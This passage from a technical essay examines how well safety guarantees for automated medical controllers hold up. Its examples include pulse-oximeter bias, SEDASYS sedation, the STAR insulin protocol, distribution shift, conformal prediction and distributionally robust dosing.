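The theorem also depends on bounds for the errors in the controller's estimates of insulin action and plasma insulin. Each bound is three times the standard deviation estimated by a Kalman filter, which makes it a probabilistic assumption, although Singh and colleagues write that the bounds should enter the design as "hard guarantees rather than probabilistic assumptions". If the chance of exceeding a bound is 0.3% at each reading, as above, and errors are independent, then with a reading every five minutes a given bound would fail at least once on 54% of days. Real errors persist from one reading to the next, so the failures would cluster on fewer days. Either way, the theorem's conclusion holds only with some probability, which the paper does not calculate.

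The assumption is weakest for the patients who differ most from the model. The filter calculates its standard deviations from assumed noise levels and population-average parameters, not from the actual errors in the individual patient, so a patient the model describes badly gets much the same bound as one it describes well.

The filter's prediction step also leaves out meals. When glucose rises after lunch, a drop in insulin action is one of the few ways the filter can account for the rise, so it lowers its estimate of insulin action even though the true value hasn't changed. The controller may then deliver more insulin than it would with a correct estimate.

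A true worst-case bound would be the largest error that any patient and any meal in the modelled set could cause. It would probably be much larger than three standard deviations. The lower limit allows only 0.004 per minute of estimation and tracking error combined, so the bound may be too large to fit.

### An average that hid a group of patients

A population figure can fail to hold for a group of patients even when the data include many of them. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. Its accuracy depends partly on skin colour. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who note that the first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago.

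The issue gained wide attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients to look for occult hypoxaemia. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines this as a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter shows more than 92%. In two large cohorts, Black patients had it nearly three times as often as White patients, according to a passage quoted in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*.

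Figures from a later study by Burnett and colleagues show how such a difference can go unnoticed. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists the study's average errors by group for 151,070 paired readings. Weighted by group size, these average less than 0.1 percentage points, which makes the oximeters look almost perfect. Even for Black patients, the average error was only 0.6 points. The spread of errors differed much more between groups, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients. If the errors followed a bell curve, the oximeter would read more than 8 points too high in about 21% of readings from Black patients and 10% of those from White patients. Collecting more readings of the same kind would have made the overall average more precise without revealing this difference.

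An overall failure rate, like an average error, can hide a group with worse results. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxaemia at least once in 134 of 860 White children (15.6%) and 38 of 180 Black children (21.1%). The combined rate is 16.5%, close to the figure for White children because they made up most of the sample.

These studies mostly compare patients by race, which is only a rough stand-in for skin colour. The consequences for patients are also less certain than the errors. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about clinical effects, although patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently do worse than those without it.

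Regulators have been slow to respond. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that, in an analysis in *JAMA*, only 25% of the agency's published summaries since 2016 for oximeters cleared for sale mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. In January 2025 the agency published new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), with recommendations for laboratory and clinical testing. Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers of existing oximeters could submit data for a 30-day review, and that the agency proposed to publish a list of those that had been through it. The FDA website still described the guidance as a draft in June 2026. The 2013 guidance stands until a final version replaces it, and neither document is binding.

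An oximeter's error becomes a control error when a machine acts on the reading. The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices gives the example of a controller that adjusts oxygen for newborns. The controller is meant to control arterial oxygen saturation, but it receives only the oximeter's reading. If the oximeter reads 4 points too high, a controller that holds the reading at 92% holds the baby's actual saturation at 88%, and a proof that the reading stays within limits would still be correct.

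### Checking the model and watching the patient

One way to look for gaps in the model is to test it on patients whose data weren't used to build it. The FDA guidance recommends this, and also asks manufacturers to show that the processes they left out are unlikely to affect the results. It expects the evaluation model to be more detailed than the one used to design the controller. Singh and colleagues found the gap in their design model by using a more detailed one. But testing on new patients can reveal a missing mechanism only if that mechanism is active in them during the test. For example, if every patient is lying in a hospital bed, a model that omits exercise will fit the new patients as well as the old ones.

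Small tests can also miss whole groups. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) for SEDASYS, a machine that sedates patients with propofol, lists an accuracy check of the pulse oximeter on 11 people but does not give their skin colour. If one in eight people in the population has dark skin, a random sample of 11 has a 23% chance of including none of them.

In a later trial of SEDASYS with 1,000 patients, race did not affect the main safety result, which was the depth and duration of low oxygen as measured by the pulse oximeter. If the oximeter read too high in patients with dark skin, both the researchers and the machine would have missed low oxygen in those patients, so the analysis by race could not rule out a difference in safety.

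A monitor compares each of the individual patient's readings during treatment with the model's prediction and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The model falsification used in the propofol simulations could serve as such a monitor, because a patient whose readings are inconsistent with every model in the set must be outside it.

A lower alarm threshold detects a mismatch between patient and model sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a glucose sensor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and exercise lowers glucose by 1 mg/dL per minute more than the model predicts. If the alarm sounds when the reading differs from the prediction by 30 mg/dL, the monitor typically takes half an hour to detect the extra drop and raises a little less than one false alarm a day. A threshold of 20 mg/dL detects it ten minutes sooner but produces about 13 false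 alarms a day. In either case, insulin given before the alarm keeps lowering glucose for hours.

A monitor that relies on a faulty sensor may detect nothing, because the wrong reading can match the prediction. Checking the sensor once against a blood sample doesn't fully solve this. In US veterans' hospitals, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that a recent reading that agreed well with a blood sample gave some assurance about later normal readings for White patients, but less for Black patients, whose oximeter errors varied more. A second sensor that works on a different principle is a better safeguard. SEDASYS also measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, so it can detect that someone has stopped breathing even if the oximeter reads too high.

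Detecting a departure doesn't always show how to respond to it. When SEDASYS detects low blood pressure, it sounds an alarm but keeps giving propofol. According to the FDA summary, the cause may be a fainting reflex, in which case reducing the dose might not be the right response, so that decision is left to the doctor.

### Calling a clinician and limiting who may be treated

When the model no longer fits the patient, the usual answer is to hand control to a person. The FDA guidance calls for a fallback mode that takes over when the device detects a fault, and for manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time. It also warns that automation makes people worse at taking over, because they trust the machine too much, lose track of the patient's condition and get out of practice. A working controller can even hide a patient's deterioration. For example, if it keeps blood pressure normal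 by steadily giving more of a drug, the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The guidance therefore recommends that devices display how much drug they have given and warn users when delivery has stayed at the maximum rate for longer than expected.

A clinician can also override the device in the unsafe direction. In the SEDASYS trial, staff pressed a button to give at least one extra dose in 267 of the 347 colonoscopies that used the machine (77%), according to the FDA summary. These doses made up 27% of the propofol that the colonoscopy patients received, and a proof about the automatic infusion would not have covered that share. The machine blocked an extra dose only within 90 seconds of the previous one, and otherwise allowed it even when the patient had stopped breathing.

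The remaining option is to limit who may be treated. The FDA approved SEDASYS only for light to moderate sedation of adults who are healthy or have mild disease, during colonoscopy or endoscopy of the upper gut. It excluded pregnant women and people with a full stomach, among others. It also required a professional trained in general anaesthesia to be available on site, mainly because 12 of the 496 patients assigned to the machine (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) under standard care. That difference could be due to chance, and patients having a colonoscopy had less trouble with low oxygen when the machine sedated them. But deep sedation can stop a patient's breathing, and the machine's purpose was to let staff without anaesthesia training give propofol.

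Restrictions of this kind make patients more like those in the evidence, but only as far as staff can recognise the relevant traits. The trial excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, but someone with undiagnosed apnoea would have passed the screening. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, among breathing events identified by airflow measurements, scoring based on oxygen readings found roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in White ones. Because of this sensor bias, a rule that excludes patients with sleep apnoea could miss more of the Black patients who have it.

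The FDA also set out how the manufacturer could have the requirement for an anaesthesia professional removed. It had to follow 7,430 patients in routine practice and show with 99% confidence that such a professional has to rescue at most one patient in 1,000. Two rescues would count as failure, as would one caused by inadequate training. This sample size suits a population guarantee, because if the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of at most one rescue in 7,430 patients would be only 0.5%. Such a study needs no physiological model, so it includes patients whom no model describes, provided that these clinics treat them and the mix of patients stays the same. But it can only bound how often such patients come to harm, and it does not identify them.

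## Does a stated risk hold when the patients change?

The rescue rate that the FDA wanted measured for SEDASYS could differ in a hospital with older or sicker patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients used to fit a distribution and the patients a device treats. It can occur when a device moves to another hospital, when many patients arrive with a new disease, or when the same patients recover and respond differently to a drug.

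In the single-dose example, suppose a clinic's patients have a median sensitivity of 75 mg/dL per unit instead of 50, with the same relative spread. The 1.35-unit dose, which took 5% of the original patients below 70 mg/dL, takes about 26% of the new patients below that level. The worst-case dose of 0.65 units still protects everyone with a sensitivity of up to 200, but the share of patients above 200 rises from about 0.03% to 0.7%. The smaller dose's failure rate grows by a larger factor than the 1.35-unit dose's, but it still harms far fewer people.

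### Two bounds on the increase

It is possible to bound the increase without knowing which patients a controller harms. Let $P$ be the old population, $Q$ the new one and $A$ the group of patients who come to harm, so that $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the failure probabilities before and after the shift. Then

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(A) \le \beta\,P(A).$$

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference in any patient group's share between the two populations. The harmed patients are one such group, so their share cannot grow by more than $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The factor $\beta$ is the largest density ratio, so no kind of patient is more than $\beta$ times as common in the new population as in the old one.

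In the example, the populations differ most in the share of patients with a sensitivity above about 61, which is 31% in the old population and 69% in the new one. The distance is therefore about 0.39, and the bound allows the failure probability to rise from 5% to 44%. The true figure is 26%, so the bound holds but is too loose for planning treatment. It is even less informative for the worst-case dose, where it allows a failure probability of 39% and the true value is 0.7%. The density ratio doesn't give a useful bound either, because it grows without limit as sensitivity rises. It is about 3 at a sensitivity of 96 and 20 at 200.

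The density ratio is more useful than the total variation distance when the mix of patients changes but no new kind of patient appears. Suppose children grow from 10% to 20% of a clinic's patients and nothing else changes. The largest density ratio is 2, so a failure probability of 1% can rise to at most 2%. The total variation distance is 0.1, which gives a looser bound of 11%.

Both bounds require information about the new patients. A hospital that has such information may be able to count failures directly, but this would reveal the shift only after patients had been harmed. After the shift in the example, a clinic giving 1.35 units would see about one patient in four fall below 70 mg/dL, so it would soon notice the problem. A clinic giving 0.65 units would treat about 140 patients, on average, before its first failure.

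### A 5% cap in intensive care

STAR (Stochastic Targeted) is an intensive-care insulin protocol that sets an explicit limit on risk. Severe illness makes the body resist insulin, often even in people without diabetes, and the resistance changes from hour to hour. Hospitals in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Gyula, Hungary, have used STAR as standard care since 2011.

A nurse measures blood glucose every one to three hours and enters the reading into a tablet computer. *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (Evans, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) describes how the software then chooses a treatment. The software calculates the insulin sensitivity that best explains the patient's recent readings. It then uses data from earlier patients on how sensitivity tends to change from that value to forecast a range for the next one to three hours, from the 5th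 to the 95th percentile. For each permitted combination of insulin and feeding, a physiological model converts this range into a range of glucose levels. Higher sensitivity means lower glucose, so the 95th percentile of sensitivity gives the 5th percentile of glucose. STAR selects a treatment that keeps this 5th percentile at or above a lower limit, usually 80 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L), so that the risk of a lower reading is at most 5%.

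STAR therefore measures the differences between patients and uses population data only for the changes within each patient. If a new hospital's patients are more sensitive on average but their sensitivity fluctuates in the same way, the stated 5% risk should still hold. It can fail if their sensitivity fluctuates more than it did in earlier patients with the same current sensitivity.

Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019), in *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, fitted the model to four-fifths of 681 treatment episodes at a time and tested its forecasts on the rest. The forecast range should contain 90% of the next sensitivity values, and it contained about 91%. A newer model, which also uses the sensitivity from an hour earlier, contained 90% to 91%, but its ranges were narrower about 70% of the time. It gives steady patients a narrower range and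 volatile patients a wider one. The older model therefore had good average coverage even though its ranges were too wide for most patients and probably too narrow for some of the others. Christchurch has since adopted the newer model, according to *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine 2020* (2020).

These tests support the 5% cap only indirectly. If a range misses 9% of values, all of the misses could be on the high side, where insulin is dangerous, without changing the coverage figure. The test episodes also came from the same collection as the episodes used for fitting, so the tests cannot show what happens in a different population.

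The cap also limits how often glucose is low, but not how low it gets. *Risk and reward* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) describes virtual trials in which nurses could wait up to six hours between readings instead of three. The share of glucose values below 80 mg/dL stayed at 1.6%, but the number of patients who fell below 40 mg/dL rose from 14 to 19 out of 681. That increase could be due to chance, although with longer gaps between readings, a sudden drop has more time to deepen before anyone notices it.

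A shift can even occur within one patient's stay. Thomas, Pretty and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes*, found that median insulin sensitivity rose by about 40% from the first six hours of treatment to the next six, and that it fluctuated much more at the start. The general forecast model pooled the hours of whole stays, and only about 14% of the hours in their data fell in the first 18 after admission, so its forecast range was too narrow for that period. In virtual trials on 287 patients, 5.5% of readings in the first 18 hours were below 80 mg/dL, slightly more than the cap allows. Using a separate model for those hours reduced this to 4.4% and raised median glucose by only about 4 mg/dL.

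The real improvement is probably smaller, because Thomas and colleagues built the separate model from the same 287 patients they tested it on. Their estimate that it could prevent up to 260 low readings a year in Christchurch is also too high. They apply the reduction of 1.1 percentage points to all 24,000 readings the unit takes in a year, but the separate model is active only during the first 18 hours. If patients spend about five days on STAR, as the paper states, those hours account for roughly 15% of the readings, and the number prevented is about 40.

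### The same protocol in three hospitals

*Safety, efficacy and clinical generalization of the STAR protocol* (Stewart, Pretty and colleagues, 2016) compares Christchurch with Gyula. Patients in Gyula were much sicker, stayed more than twice as long in intensive care and received insulin by continuous infusion instead of hourly injections. *Model-based glycemic control in a Malaysian intensive care unit* (2019) describes a trial in a third hospital, which chose a higher target range.

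| | Christchurch | Gyula | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 267 | 47 | 81 (142 episodes) |
| Target range (mg/dL) | 80 to 145 | 80 to 145 | 108 to 180 |
| Glucose in the target range | 82.6% | 85.7% | 60.7% |
| Below the target range | 1.4% | 1.9% | about 11% |
| Below 72 mg/dL | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 28.4% |
| At least one reading below 40 mg/dL | 4 patients | 2 patients | 5 episodes |

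STAR transferred well to Gyula. In both hospitals, glucose was below the lower limit less than 2% of the time, well within the 5% cap. The comparison leaves out many episodes, including 46% of those in Christchurch, mostly because doctors had set a different target. With only 47 patients in Gyula, the true share of patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL could be between about 0.5% and 14.5%.

Small risks per reading also add up the longer a patient stays on the protocol. In Gyula, 53% of patients had at least one reading below 72 mg/dL, compared with 26% in Christchurch, where patients typically spent half as long on the protocol.

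The Malaysian results are harder to interpret. Glucose was below 72 mg/dL only 0.8% of the time, which the paper counts as meeting the 5% cap. But according to the paper, STAR places the 5th percentile at the lower end of the target range, which was 108 mg/dL in this trial, and the paper's figures imply that about 11% of values were below that. Bad forecasts may be one cause, but STAR also can't reduce insulin for a patient who is receiving none, and the hospital controlled feeding separately. One patient's glucose fell below 40 mg/dL because feeding had stopped. The low readings were also concentrated in a few episodes, with more than 5% of readings below 72 mg/dL in 14 of the 142.

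High glucose was a much bigger problem. Most of the Malaysian patients had very low insulin sensitivity, lower than in Christchurch. The paper questions whether forecasts fitted to Christchurch patients are accurate for them. But the higher target, the separate feeding and high glucose at the start of treatment may explain much of the difference. Counting how often a patient's next sensitivity fell inside the forecast range would show whether the forecasts themselves had failed.

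Patient populations can also change within weeks. *The excess insulin requirement in severe COVID‐19 compared to non‐COVID‐19 viral pneumonitis* compares COVID-19 patients treated in one intensive care unit between March and June 2020 with matched patients treated earlier for other viral lung infections. The COVID-19 patients needed more insulin. STAR could adapt to such a change because it keeps re-estimating each patient's insulin sensitivity, whereas a fixed dosing table based on the earlier patients would have given too little insulin.

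### Controllers trained on a single patient

STAR's forecasts come from hundreds of patients, whereas *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests controllers that each learned from only one. The controllers recommend insulin doses and meals. Kwon and colleagues trained them with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, in which software learns by trial and error how to act, subject to a limit on the average penalty for unsafe outcomes during training. Using a simulator of the UVA/Padova type, they trained each controller on one virtual patient from a cohort, such as adults with type 1 diabetes, and tested it on nine others.

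For seven of the eight algorithms, mean time in range fell from 83–89% on the training patients to 74–78% on the new ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues had set targets of a time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on an index that penalises low glucose more than high. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but neither on the new ones. The eighth had never learned the task and kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

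Kwon and colleagues conclude that safety achieved in training does not reliably carry over to new patients. However, their experiment tests extrapolation from one patient to others, which a population guarantee does not cover. The total variation distance between one patient and a population of varied patients is 1, so the bound above would allow a failure probability of 100%. A designer with a fitted distribution would train on many virtual patients, and the loss of safety might then be much smaller. Training on nine patients and testing on the tenth would give some idea of that loss. The tests also ran for seven simulated days, while training used single days, so errors had more time to build up. Even so, the seven algorithms exceeded the usual clinical target of 70%.

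### A shield that relies on forecasts

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks a controller's recommendations while the controller is in use. The shield uses a neural network that adapts to the patient's recent data to forecast glucose for up to two hours under several possible doses and meals. If the forecast for an option falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes the controller less likely to choose that option. When glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate, whatever the forecast.

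| Virtual patients | Change in time in range with the shield, across the eight algorithms |
|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, with pump | −0.2 to +8.1 points |
| Type 2 diabetes, with pump | +2.0 to +14.2 points |
| Type 2 diabetes, without pump | +0.7 to +11.8 points |

With the shield, the seven working algorithms gained about 3 to 9 points on average across the three groups, recovering part of what they had lost. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6 points for type 1 diabetes, but this appears to leave out the two algorithms that got slightly worse. The average over all eight is 4.5 points. Among patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did more harm than good. Its large insulin corrections caused low glucose, so it recommended food, which raised glucose again.

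A theorem about the shield assumes that, for any action, the probability that the forecast ever exceeds true glucose by more than 10 mg/dL is at most $\alpha$. If the shield permits only actions whose forecasts stay at or above 80 mg/dL, true glucose then stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the forecast period. The proof is essentially the subtraction $80-10=70$, and the hard part is justifying the assumption about the forecast. A network fitted to earlier patients can be wrong about a new patient for the same reasons as the controller it is meant to correct. Its mean error in simulation is only 2.8 mg/dL, but that does not show how often the largest error in two hours exceeds 10. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

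The implemented shield also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes the controller less likely to recommend a flagged dose but does not prevent it from doing so. It also stops checking forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it intervene too often. The theorem therefore does not cover patients who are about to have hypoglycaemia or already have a mild form of it.

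### Margins taken from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin such as the shield's 10 mg/dL from data instead of assuming it. The designer takes $N$ patients whose data played no part in fitting the forecast, and gives each a score, such as the largest amount by which the forecast overestimated that patient's glucose. The margin is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

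With 99 patients and $\alpha$ at 5%, $k$ is 95. If the next patient is exchangeable with the first 99, meaning that the order in which the 100 patients arrive doesn't affect the probabilities, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Only five of those ranks lie above the margin, so the probability that the new score exceeds it is at most 5%. If the 95th smallest score were 18 mg/dL, the shield would have to reject forecasts below 88 mg/dL to protect a limit of 70.

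Conformal prediction needs neither a fitted distribution nor a correct physiological model, and a poor forecast only makes the margin larger. But the next patient has to come from the same population as the earlier ones. If the designer in the single-dose example had data on many patients and used sensitivity as the score, conformal prediction would give nearly the same dose as the fitted distribution, and the same 26% of patients would fall below 70 after the shift.

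How much of the guarantee a designer can restore depends on what they know about the shift. If they know the density ratio, which measures how much more or less common each kind of patient has become, weighted conformal prediction can weight each old score by that ratio. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for any given input does not. For STAR, an influx of patients with low sensitivity would be a covariate shift if they fluctuated like earlier patients with the same sensitivity. The first 18 hours are a different kind of shift, because patients with the same current sensitivity fluctuate more than they do later. Designers usually have to estimate the density ratio, and errors in the estimate weaken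 the guarantee.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if the designer knows only that the total variation distance is at most $\rho$, the guaranteed probability falls by at most $\rho$. To keep the failure probability at 5%, the designer can set the margin for $5\%-\rho$. This works for a distance of 0.02, but a distance of 0.05 leaves nothing of the 5%, and the distance in the single-dose example was 0.39. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) enlarges the margin using a different measure of distance, but the designer still has to supply a limit on the shift. Both methods guard against every distribution within a stated distance, which is also the idea behind ambiguity sets.

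Sometimes patients change gradually, so that recent data are more relevant than old data. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each earlier patient a fixed weight and bounds the loss. In the form used by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{score} \le \text{margin}) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_i\, d_i ,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the share of the total weight given to patient $i$, and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data as they stand and the data with patient $i$ and the new patient swapped. Suppose $d_i$ is 0.2 for the older patients and zero for the recent ones. If the older patients carry half the weight, coverage of 95% could fall to 85%. If they carry a tenth, it stays at 93% or more. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent data for this reason.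 The price is that fewer patients effectively determine the margin, and the designer has to choose the weights without knowing the distances.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not assume a limit on the size of the shift. It widens the margin around a forecast after a miss and narrows it when outcomes fall within it. But it only controls the rate of misses averaged over time, so a patient could have several episodes of low glucose before the margin is wide enough. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that control methods based on adaptive conformal prediction generally fail to provide probabilistic guarantees.

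### When the controller causes the shift

A controller can also invalidate its own margin. Suppose designers calibrate the margin with a cautious controller and the forecasts prove accurate. They then reduce the margin, the controller gives larger doses, and patients reach states where the forecasts are less accurate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that switching on its safety filter may change which states the system visits. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of interacting machines that update their margins.

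*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the controller in steps. In one of its simulations, a car plans a path near a pedestrian, who may react to its driving. If changing the car's controls by an amount $\Delta$ can move the pedestrian by at most $L\Delta$, adding $L\Delta$ to the margin preserves the guarantee for the new plan. The car then drives under the new plan, and the designers recalibrate with the new data.

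In the single-dose example, raising the dose by 0.1 units lowers glucose by up to 20 mg/dL in a patient with a sensitivity of 200, so the margin would have to grow by 20 mg/dL. Because 200 is the upper end of the worst-case interval, the probability guarantee now depends on a worst-case bound. The method also has to start from a plan already known to be safe.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the density ratio instead. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $x$. The average loss $\ell$ under a new policy $\pi_1$ equals a reweighted average under the old policy $\pi_0$:

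$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell(x,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right].$$

The designer wrote both policies, so they know this ratio exactly, unlike the density ratio between two groups of patients. Suppose an old policy gives 2 units of insulin in 10% of cases and 1 unit in the rest, and low glucose follows in 1% of all cases, always after 2 units. A new policy that gives 2 units in 30% of cases would raise the risk to 3%. Capping the ratio at 2 limits the larger dose to 20% of cases and the risk to 2%. Prinster and colleagues chose the cap using data collected under the old policy, and corrected for the limited amount of data. They tested the method on medical question answering and the design of biological molecules.

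For dosing, the method requires old data in which similar patients received different doses at random. Most controllers calculate a single dose from the readings, so a new controller that gives a different dose has no old cases to reweight. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same. If a ward fills with a new kind of patient, the ratio between the two policies is still known exactly, but the old losses no longer show what each dose will do.

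## Can worst-case and probabilistic guarantees be combined?

The population guarantee already assumes the worst case for meals and sensor errors. Probabilistic reachability programs such as ProbReach can also give some parameters a distribution and others only a range. Designers can combine the two guarantees in other ways, such as guarding against the worst distribution instead of the worst patient, or setting an absolute limit only for severe harm. They can also use a patient's own records to shrink the modelled set, or build an alarm that works without knowing the patient's parameters.

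### The worst distribution in a set

An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. For the single-dose example, with ambiguity set $\mathcal A$, the designer requires

$$\sup_{F\in\mathcal A}\ \Pr_{S\sim F}\,[\,S\,u > 130\,]\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

At most a share $\varepsilon$ of patients may have glucose that falls below 70 mg/dL, whichever distribution in the set is correct. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea of planning for the worst distribution in a set to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Control engineers call their version distributionally robust control.

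Suppose a designer trusts the log-normal shape and the log standard deviation of 0.4, but knows only that the median sensitivity at a clinic lies between 50 and 75 mg/dL per unit. Raising the median raises every percentile, so the worst distribution has median 75. Its 95th percentile is $75\,e^{1.645\times0.4}\approx 145$, and the dose is $130/145\approx0.90$ units.

| Guarantee | Dose | Share below 70 if the median is 50 | Share below 70 if the median is 75 |
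|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for the fitted distribution | 1.35 units | 5% | 26% |
| 5% for every median from 50 to 75 | 0.90 units | 0.4% | 5% |
| Every sensitivity up to 200 | 0.65 units | 0.03% | 0.7% |

A patient with a sensitivity of 50 ends at about 155 mg/dL after 0.90 units, compared with 133 after the largest dose and 168 after the smallest. But up to one patient in twenty may fall below 70, and a patient with a sensitivity of 200 would end at about 20 mg/dL. The result also depends on having the right spread. If the log standard deviation could be as high as 0.54, the upper end of the interval estimated earlier from 30 patients, the dose would drop to 0.71 units, close to the worst-case dose.

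### Sets built from averages or from distances

Designers rarely know the shape of a distribution as well as this example assumes. A moment-based ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, whatever its shape. The log-normal distribution with median 50 has a mean of about 54 and a standard deviation of about 23. By a standard inequality, at most 5% of any population with these two values can lie above

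$$54.2 + \sqrt{19}\times 22.6 \approx 152 ,$$

so the dose is about 0.85 units. This is smaller than the 0.90 units above, even though this set allows no shift in the average at all. The population that forces the dose down has 95% of its patients at a sensitivity of exactly 49 and the other 5% at exactly 152. Kuhn and colleagues make the general point that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include some implausible ones. More data does not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the mean and variance. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) calls this conservatism irreducible.

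A Wasserstein ambiguity set instead contains every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution, usually the measured patients themselves. The distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to change patients' sensitivities to turn one population into the other. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, prove a simple test for this kind of set. Let $d_i$ be the distance of the $i$-th most vulnerable of $N$ patients from harm. For a set of radius $R>0$, a decision keeps the failure probability at or below $\varepsilon$ exactly when

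$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} d_i \ \ge\ R .$$

The left-hand side is the smallest shift in sensitivities, averaged over all patients, that would push a share $\varepsilon$ of them into harm. If it is at least $R$, the largest shift the set allows, no distribution in the set can harm more than that share. For example, a dose of 1 unit harms anyone whose sensitivity reaches 130 mg/dL per unit. If the five most sensitive of 100 measured patients have sensitivities of 125, 115, 108, 103 and 99, their distances from harm are 5, 15, 22, 27 and 31. These add up to 100, an average of 1 over all 100 patients, so for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the dose passes for any radius up to 1 mg/dL per unit.

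With the fitted log-normal distribution as the reference, a radius of 1 allows a dose of about 0.98 units, and a radius of 4.2 lowers it to the worst-case dose of 0.65. A set that includes the shift in the median from 50 to 75 needs a radius of about 27. It allows only 0.20 units, less than a third of the worst-case dose, because it also contains populations in which one patient in twenty has a sensitivity above 650. Requiring that no sensitivity exceed 200 raises the dose only to 0.65. The set of medians from 50 to 75 also includes the shifted clinic but allows 0.90 units, because it assumes much more about the form the shift can take.

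Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, also find that treating shifts in every direction alike leads to overly cautious control. Their method learns which directions matter for the task and shapes the set accordingly. They tested it on numerical examples and inventory control, not on patients.

The designer can use statistics to choose the radius. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) makes it large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, given independent samples. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) calls this containment "a fundamental postulate" of the field. Achieving it with a small radius requires many patients, because the distance between two populations is never smaller than the difference between their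 means, so the radius has to cover at least the likely error in the mean. In the single-dose example, 95% confidence with a radius of 1 requires roughly 2,000 patients or more. With fewer than about 110, the radius exceeds 4.2 and the designer might as well use the worst-case dose. The scenario approach supported a typical dose of about 1.05 units with 59 patients, so it is the better choice for a designer worried only about sampling error.

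The advantage of an ambiguity set is that it can also cover a later change in the patients. But today's samples cannot determine how much radius to add for that change, so the designer has to choose the amount by judgement. The type of distance also matters. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann point out that sets built with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference, exclude any distribution that gives weight to values the reference distribution rules out. If the reference is a list of measured patients, such a set cannot account for a patient more sensitive than all of them.

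### An absolute limit for severe harm

A split specification gives different harms different kinds of guarantee. The US rule for glucose sensors has this form, with minimum shares of accurate readings and two errors that may never occur. For a dose, the designer might require

$$G \ge 54 \ \text{ for every } S \le 200 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{S\sim F}\,[\,G \ge 70\,] \ge 0.95 .$$

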